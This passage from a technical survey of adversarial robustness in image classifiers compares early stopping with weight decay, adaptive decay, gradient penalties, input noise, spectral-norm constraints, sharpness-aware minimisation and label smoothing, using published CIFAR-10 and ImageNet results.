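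Their linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature is 6 or −6 depending on the class, and 999 others are pure noise with variance 1. The attacker may shift the useful feature by up to 4, which is too little to change its sign. With 50 training examples, a classifier can also separate the classes using accidental patterns in the noise.

Standard training gives the useful feature a weight proportional to 6, while the vector of noise weights has a length of about 4.5. In adversarial training, the attack shrinks the useful feature to 2 or −2, so its weight is proportional to only 2, while the noise weights stay the same. On a new example under attack, the useful feature contributes 6 × 2 = 12 to the standard classifier's score and 2 × 2 = 4 to the adversarially trained classifier's score. The noise in both scores has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The robust error is less than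 1% for standard training and about 18% for adversarial training.

The result applies to an unusual situation, because the lighting changes are visible and directly obscure the bird. With more than about 200 training images, adversarial training gave the lower robust error. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about imperceptible perturbations on large datasets, but it shows that choosing the best checkpoint can't compensate for training in which the network learns too little from the useful features.

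### Whether leading methods still stop early

Choosing an early checkpoint is still standard in fast adversarial training. Pan uses the protocol of a benchmark covering 21 methods. The protocol measures accuracy under PGD on held-out images after every epoch, selects the best checkpoint, and keeps a running average of the weights. Pan's method uses resets but still returns the checkpoint with the best held-out robust accuracy.

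Early stopping is no longer the main remedy for robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial solutions. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call training on synthetic images arguably the most effective approach so far. A diffusion model generates these images by gradually removing noise. Huang and colleagues add between 1 million and 50 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images. They improve the results further by training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations.

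Their recipe builds on *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which described selecting the checkpoint with the best held-out performance as the default. The earlier semi-supervised experiments show a reason to combine synthetic data with checkpoint selection. More data can prevent a steady decline in robust accuracy, but the accuracy can still vary considerably between checkpoints.

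The success of synthetic images also complicates the explanation that networks need more data. The diffusion models in this recipe need no additional real images, so they can't add information beyond what their own training set contains. Part of the benefit may come from showing the classifier so many different images that it can't memorise each one. That would fit the finding that robust overfitting comes from fitting the hardest examples, and would explain why a large supply of generated images can prevent much of the overfitting that early stopping used to prevent.

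## Weight decay, gradient penalties and other regularisers compared with early stopping

Early stopping limits how far a network's weights move from their starting values. Weight decay limits how far they are from zero, gradient penalties limit the network's slope at the training examples, and norm constraints limit how much each layer can stretch its input. These differences may not matter much for ordinary accuracy. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop found close similarities between early stopping, penalty terms and training with noise, though he still recommended penalty terms for most practical applications. The differences matter more when an attacker chooses the input changes, because the attacker can exploit weights that have no effect on accuracy on unaltered inputs.

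### What weight decay removes and early stopping leaves

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step:

w ← w − η(∇L + λw)

Here η is the learning rate, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and λ the strength of the decay. If a weight is attached to a pixel that is black in every MNIST image, only the decay term acts on it, and each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. By time t (the number of steps times η), the weight has shrunk to exp(−λt) of its initial value. With λ = 0.01 and t = 300, about 5% of it remains. Without weight decay, the weight keeps its initial value no matter when training stops.

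The match between stopping at time t and a ridge penalty of 1/t doesn't hold unless training starts from zero. In a direction where the data don't vary, the ridge solution has a weight of zero, while early stopping keeps the initial weight. Gradient descent with weight decay λ gets close to the ridge solution only if training lasts several times 1/λ, since 37% of the initial weight remains at t = 1/λ.

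The table shows the effect on robustness in the two-feature example, again with a budget of 0.3. It gives the adversarial risk for two poor starting points, without weight decay and with λ = 0.15, the best ridge penalty for this budget.

| Time t | From (0, −3), no decay | From (0, −3), λ = 0.15 | From (0, 3), no decay | From (0, 3), λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.46 | 1.45 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
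| 10 | 1.91 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 1.89 | 0.53 |
| convergence | 2.34 | 0.53 | 2.34 | 0.53 |

With weight decay, neither the starting point nor the stopping time matters once training has run long enough. Stopping at t = 3 is now a mistake from either starting point. The weight decay coefficient λ still has to suit the attacker's budget, as the stopping time did without weight decay.

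Common training settings for CIFAR-10 shrink unused initial weights quickly. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the weight decay is 0.0005 and an epoch has about 350 steps. A momentum of 0.9 makes each step effectively ten times as large, so an unused weight loses about 16% of its size per epoch and falls to 5% of its initial size after about 17 epochs. A network stopped after a few dozen epochs with these settings keeps little of its initial weights in unused directions.

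Weight decay of ordinary strength leaves most of a network's learned fragility in place. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) used standard training with a weight decay of 0.0005 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 94.5%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 31.7% with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual 128/255.

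### Adaptive weight decay and the length of training

In adversarial training, the weight decay coefficient λ is hard to choose. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 17 values of λ. With small values, the network showed robust overfitting. Large values prevented this but also kept the network from fitting the training data well. Even the best value, 0.00089, left some robust overfitting.

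Their remedy recalculates λ at every step:

λₜ = c · ‖∇L‖ / ‖w‖

The pull towards zero is then always c times as long as the loss gradient, or 2.2% of its length when c = 0.022. Large gradients late in training, such as those from wrongly labelled examples, therefore strengthen the decay. The decay also vanishes when a network fits its data so well that the loss gradient vanishes, a drawback because any remaining unused initial weights then stop shrinking.

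Adaptive decay raised accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 from 45.19% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.53% to 27.15% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.31% to 87.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.15% to 61.39% on CIFAR-100. The length of the CIFAR-10 network's weight vector fell from 35.6 to 7.1. That reduction can't explain the gain by itself, because batch normalisation cancels the overall scale of the weights in the layers before it. However, smaller weights make each update larger relative to the weights, which changes training.

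Ghiasi and colleagues also varied the length of training. They tuned ordinary weight decay separately for each length but kept the adaptive setting fixed. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Epochs in the run | CIFAR-10, ordinary decay | CIFAR-10, adaptive decay | CIFAR-100, ordinary decay | CIFAR-100, adaptive decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% | 25.1% | 26.4% |
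| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% | 23.4% | 26.7% |
| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 26.4% |
| 300 | 44.5% | 48.8% | 22.3% | 26.4% |

Ghiasi and colleagues took every figure from an early-stopped checkpoint, chosen by its accuracy under a three-step PGD attack on held-out images, so these experiments combine early stopping with weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the 50-epoch run beat the best checkpoint of the 300-epoch run by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, probably because the learning rate falls gradually over the whole run and is still high when the longer run reaches epoch 50.

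Adaptive decay makes the length of training matter less. Training for 200 epochs instead of 50 lowered accuracy with ordinary decay by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. With adaptive decay, accuracy rose by half a point on CIFAR-10 and stayed level on CIFAR-100, though it still fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 between 100 and 300 epochs. The CIFAR-100 results for 200 and 300 epochs are identical under every attack, so one row may be a copy of the other.

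The table also shows that much of adaptive decay's headline gain comes from comparing it with a baseline that has trained too long. On CIFAR-10, it leads by 4.3 points at 200 epochs but by only 1.5 at 50. When each method is trained for its best length, the lead is 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100.

The table contains no final checkpoints, so it can't show how much early stopping still adds to adaptive decay. Ghiasi and colleagues' validation curves suggest it adds little, because robust accuracy no longer fell late in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for BETA, a form of adversarial training in which the attacker tries directly to make a wrong class outscore the right one. BETA did about as well as other methods when all stopped early but much better at the last checkpoint, so it reduces the need for early stopping without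 improving on the best result early stopping gives.

Like early stopping, adaptive weight decay may also keep a network from fitting some wrong labels. In standard training on CIFAR-100, two ResNet50s reached the same test accuracy of 83.2%, but the one with adaptive decay fitted 95.3% of the training images and the other 98.6%. Many of the images it left unfitted had wrong or ambiguous labels. Ghiasi and colleagues didn't test these networks with adversarial attacks, so we don't know whether the one with adaptive decay had fewer pockets of error.

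### Penalising the slope directly

A gradient penalty targets the sensitivity itself. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained on unaltered images with the loss

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of the pixels. The penalty sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries to match an ℓ∞ attack. For an ℓ2 attack, it would use the gradient's ℓ2 length. Early stopping has no such setting to match to the attack.

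The experiments applied the penalty to a Swin transformer, an image classifier with smooth activation functions, on ImageNet. The baseline was adversarial training that used three PGD steps with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 1/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 2/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
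| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

This is the strongest result here for any method that never trains on perturbed images. The AutoAttack results make gradient masking unlikely to be the main explanation, although a gradient penalty could easily cause it. A network can shrink its loss gradient just by becoming overconfident, as in the two-pixel example. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also checked that robust accuracy falls towards zero as the perturbation budget grows, which often doesn't happen when a network masks its gradients.

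The result depends heavily on the activation function. With the same penalty, a ResNet-50 using ReLU reached only 16.94% clean accuracy and 6.82% robust accuracy. With GeLU, a smooth alternative, it reached 60.34% and 30.00%, close to the 59.34% and 32.64% from adversarial training. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight can change the input gradient abruptly, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower the penalty. This may be why earlier researchers, who mostly used ReLU networks, found gradient penalties disappointing.

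Robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising their size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

A Jacobian penalty, λ‖∂f/∂x‖², applies the same idea to the scores f instead of the loss. For a linear model with one output, it is the ridge penalty. It therefore also shrinks unused initial weights, because it includes the slope with respect to every pixel, even one that is always black. In classification, however, shrinking all the scores by the same factor lowers the penalty without moving the decision boundary.

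Margin losses close this loophole by dividing the gap between two scores by its slope:

R = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_k is the score of a rival class, and the norm is the dual of the attack norm. In the two-pixel example, R equals the decision distance, whatever the scale of the weights. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes two losses that penalise an example when R falls below a chosen target. The simpler one treats the slope as a constant during weight updates, which saves computation but means an update can raise R only by widening the score gap. The other, DyART, searches for the boundary point nearest each example and prioritises the examples closest to the boundary, because moving the boundary away from one example can bring it nearer to another.

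### Noise on the inputs

Adding random noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect as a gradient penalty. If each input value receives independent noise of variance σ², the average squared error becomes approximately

(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) · (sum of the second derivatives of f)

The last term has no lower bound, so minimising this expression directly can fail. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for training, the extra terms reduce to a single non-negative term containing only first derivatives. In linear regression the second derivatives of f are zero, and *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) shows that noise of variance σ² is exactly equivalent to a ridge penalty with λ = σ². Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore shrinks an unused initial weight at the same rate as a weight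 decay of 0.01.

The noise has to be much larger than the attack. If the noise vector has about the same length ε as the perturbation, each of its d entries has a variance of ε²/d. The penalty is then ε²‖∇f‖²/d, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 times weaker than the full penalty of ε²‖∇f‖². To reach the full penalty, each entry needs a standard deviation of ε. With the usual ℓ2 budget of 128/255, that is half the pixel range, enough to obscure the image. This calculation uses the rule λ = ε² from linear regression, so it is only a rough guide for deep networks, but it shows why imperceptible noise does little to protect against imperceptible attacks.

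The kind of noise also affects whether the initial weights can be removed. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) finds that multiplying each input by a random factor close to 1 acts much like weight decay in deep linear networks trained with discrete steps. But multiplying a black pixel by any factor leaves it black, so multiplicative noise can't remove the weights attached to always-black pixels, whereas additive noise can.

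### Limiting the gain of each layer

Spectral-norm constraints limit how much each layer can stretch its input, for example by replacing the weight matrix W with W/‖W‖ whenever ‖W‖ exceeds 1. Parseval constraints also push the rows of W towards unit length and right angles to each other, usually with a penalty proportional to ‖WWᵀ − I‖². If every layer has a norm of at most 1, the network's Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 changes is at most 1.

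Lipschitz constraints can prove that small perturbations won't change a network's answer, while the evidence for the other methods is only that attacks failed. If the network has Lipschitz constant K and its top score leads every other score by at least g, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than g/(√2 · K) can change the answer. With K = 1, a lead of 0.71 guarantees a distance of at least 0.5 to the decision boundary. Rescaling the final scores changes g and K by the same factor, so it doesn't improve the guarantee.

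The constraint also rules out harmless networks, such as the earlier pair of layers that cancel each other out. Limiting each layer caps unused initial weights but does not specifically remove them. A square Parseval layer preserves the length of every input change, so the change from brightening an always-black pixel passes through at full strength.

### Flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the weights instead of the inputs:

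min over w of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) ]

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change to them. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), measuring robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. On CIFAR-10, SAM with ρ = 0.4, where ρ limits the size of the weight change, raised robust accuracy from 31.7% to 51.8%, and clean accuracy hardly changed (94.5% and 94.7%). On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 11.4% to 25.4% and clean accuracy from 76.5% to 78.7%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a larger improvement in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 3.4%, but that baseline used Adam, which did worse than SGD in their tests.

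These gains are limited to a very small budget. A change of 32/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Adversarial training reached 84.8% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget but lowered clean accuracy by about five points. The paper gives two AutoAttack figures for ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 47.8% and 57.8%, so comparisons between values of ρ are unreliable.

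Zhang and colleagues argue that SAM makes networks rely more on robust features, and prove this in the model of one strong feature and many weak ones. The proven effect is small. SAM multiplies the relative weight of the strong feature by about 1 + 2ρ²/3 when ρ is small. In the earlier example with 1,000 weak features, even ρ = 0.5 would raise this weight only from about 15 to about 17, far below the roughly 125 needed to withstand the attack.

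Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, offer another explanation. For each attacked network, they trained four more from different random seeds. If a perturbation fooled the attacked network but hardly changed the combined output of the other four, they classed it as an "adversarial bug", meaning that it exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network's weights. Bugs were common at small perturbation budgets, while attacks at larger budgets mostly exploited patterns that all the networks had learned. They found that SAM protects mainly against bugs, which would explain why its benefit shows up at tiny budgets and implies that the benefit fades at larger ones. They used 100-step PGD attacks, so gradient masking could account for some of the protection.

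ASAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation, also helps in adversarial training, but only with the right weight decay. On CIFAR-100 with perturbations of up to 8/255, Ghiasi and colleagues got 22.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a decay of 0.0005, whether or not they used ASAM. Raising the decay to 0.0028 with ASAM gave 26.4%, and adaptive decay with ASAM gave 29.5%. All of these runs used early stopping.

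### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with 1 − α + α/K, and the targets of 0 for the others with α/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the targets are 0.19 and 0.09, and the loss is lowest when the correct score exceeds each of the others by log(0.19/0.09), about 0.75. Training therefore doesn't push the scores to keep growing. If long training were harmful because it made the scores grow, label smoothing should be an excellent defence.

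Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using standard training, α = 0.9 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD with 18 restarts, each with a different target class | 25.02% | 50.34% |
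| PGD with 20 restarts from varied outputs | 0.15% | 49.13% |

The apparent robustness was almost entirely gradient masking. Accuracy rose when PGD took more, smaller steps, which was a warning sign because a finer search should reduce accuracy at least as much. Fu and colleagues had also chosen α = 0.9 because it gave the best accuracy under PGD, which amounts to choosing the setting that masks gradients most effectively. The network's scores stayed small throughout, yet it was as fragile as an ordinary network. Small scores alone therefore cannot explain any robustness that early stopping provides.

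Masking is usually less extreme than this. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a single-step adversarial training method that reaches 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. This gap of about nine points is larger than most of the differences between the regularisers compared here, so a gain of a few points measured only with PGD is weak evidence of better robustness.

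### What each method costs

Weight decay, input noise and label smoothing add almost no computation to a training step. SAM computes two gradients per step instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 0.75 seconds per batch for standard training, 1.85 for their gradient penalty and 2.94 for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

Early stopping shortens training, but finding the most robust checkpoint takes extra computation. Ghiasi and colleagues held out a tenth of the images and attacked them with three PGD steps after each epoch. This adds about 5% to the computation of seven-step adversarial training, but would add more than a third to that of standard training.

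Early stopping saves compute mainly during tuning, because one run passes through every possible stopping time, while each new penalty value needs its own run. Ghiasi and colleagues tried 17 values for ordinary weight decay and 9 for the adaptive version. For someone with enough compute for only one run, this may matter more than a percentage point or two of robust accuracy.

In the table, "unused initial weights" are those in directions where the training data don't vary.

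| Method | Quantity controlled | Effect on unused initial weights | Dependence on the attack norm | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Distance from the initial weights | None | Same path for every norm; near-optimal in linear regression for ℓ2 | Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255: robust error of 43.2% instead of 51.4% (PGD) |
| Weight decay | Distance from zero | Shrinks them by exp(−λt) | Suits ℓ2 in linear regression | Adaptive version in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255: 50.0% instead of 45.2% (AutoAttack) |
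| Gradient penalty | Slope at the training examples | Shrinks them | Can match any norm through its dual | Standard training on ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255: 51.6% instead of 0% (AutoAttack) |
| Spectral-norm and Parseval constraints | Gain of each layer | Cap them without removing them | Usually ℓ2 | Proven limit on sensitivity, often loose |
| Additive input noise | Approximately the slope | Shrinks them by exp(−σ²t) in linear regression | Suits ℓ2 | Exact match with ridge in linear regression |
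| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Rise in loss when the weights change | None, since they don't affect the training loss | Not matched to any norm | Standard training on CIFAR-10, ℓ2 32/255: 51.8% instead of 31.7% (AutoAttack) |
| Label smoothing | Gap between the scores | None | Not matched to any norm | Standard training on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255: 74.8% under PGD, 0.15% under a stronger attack |
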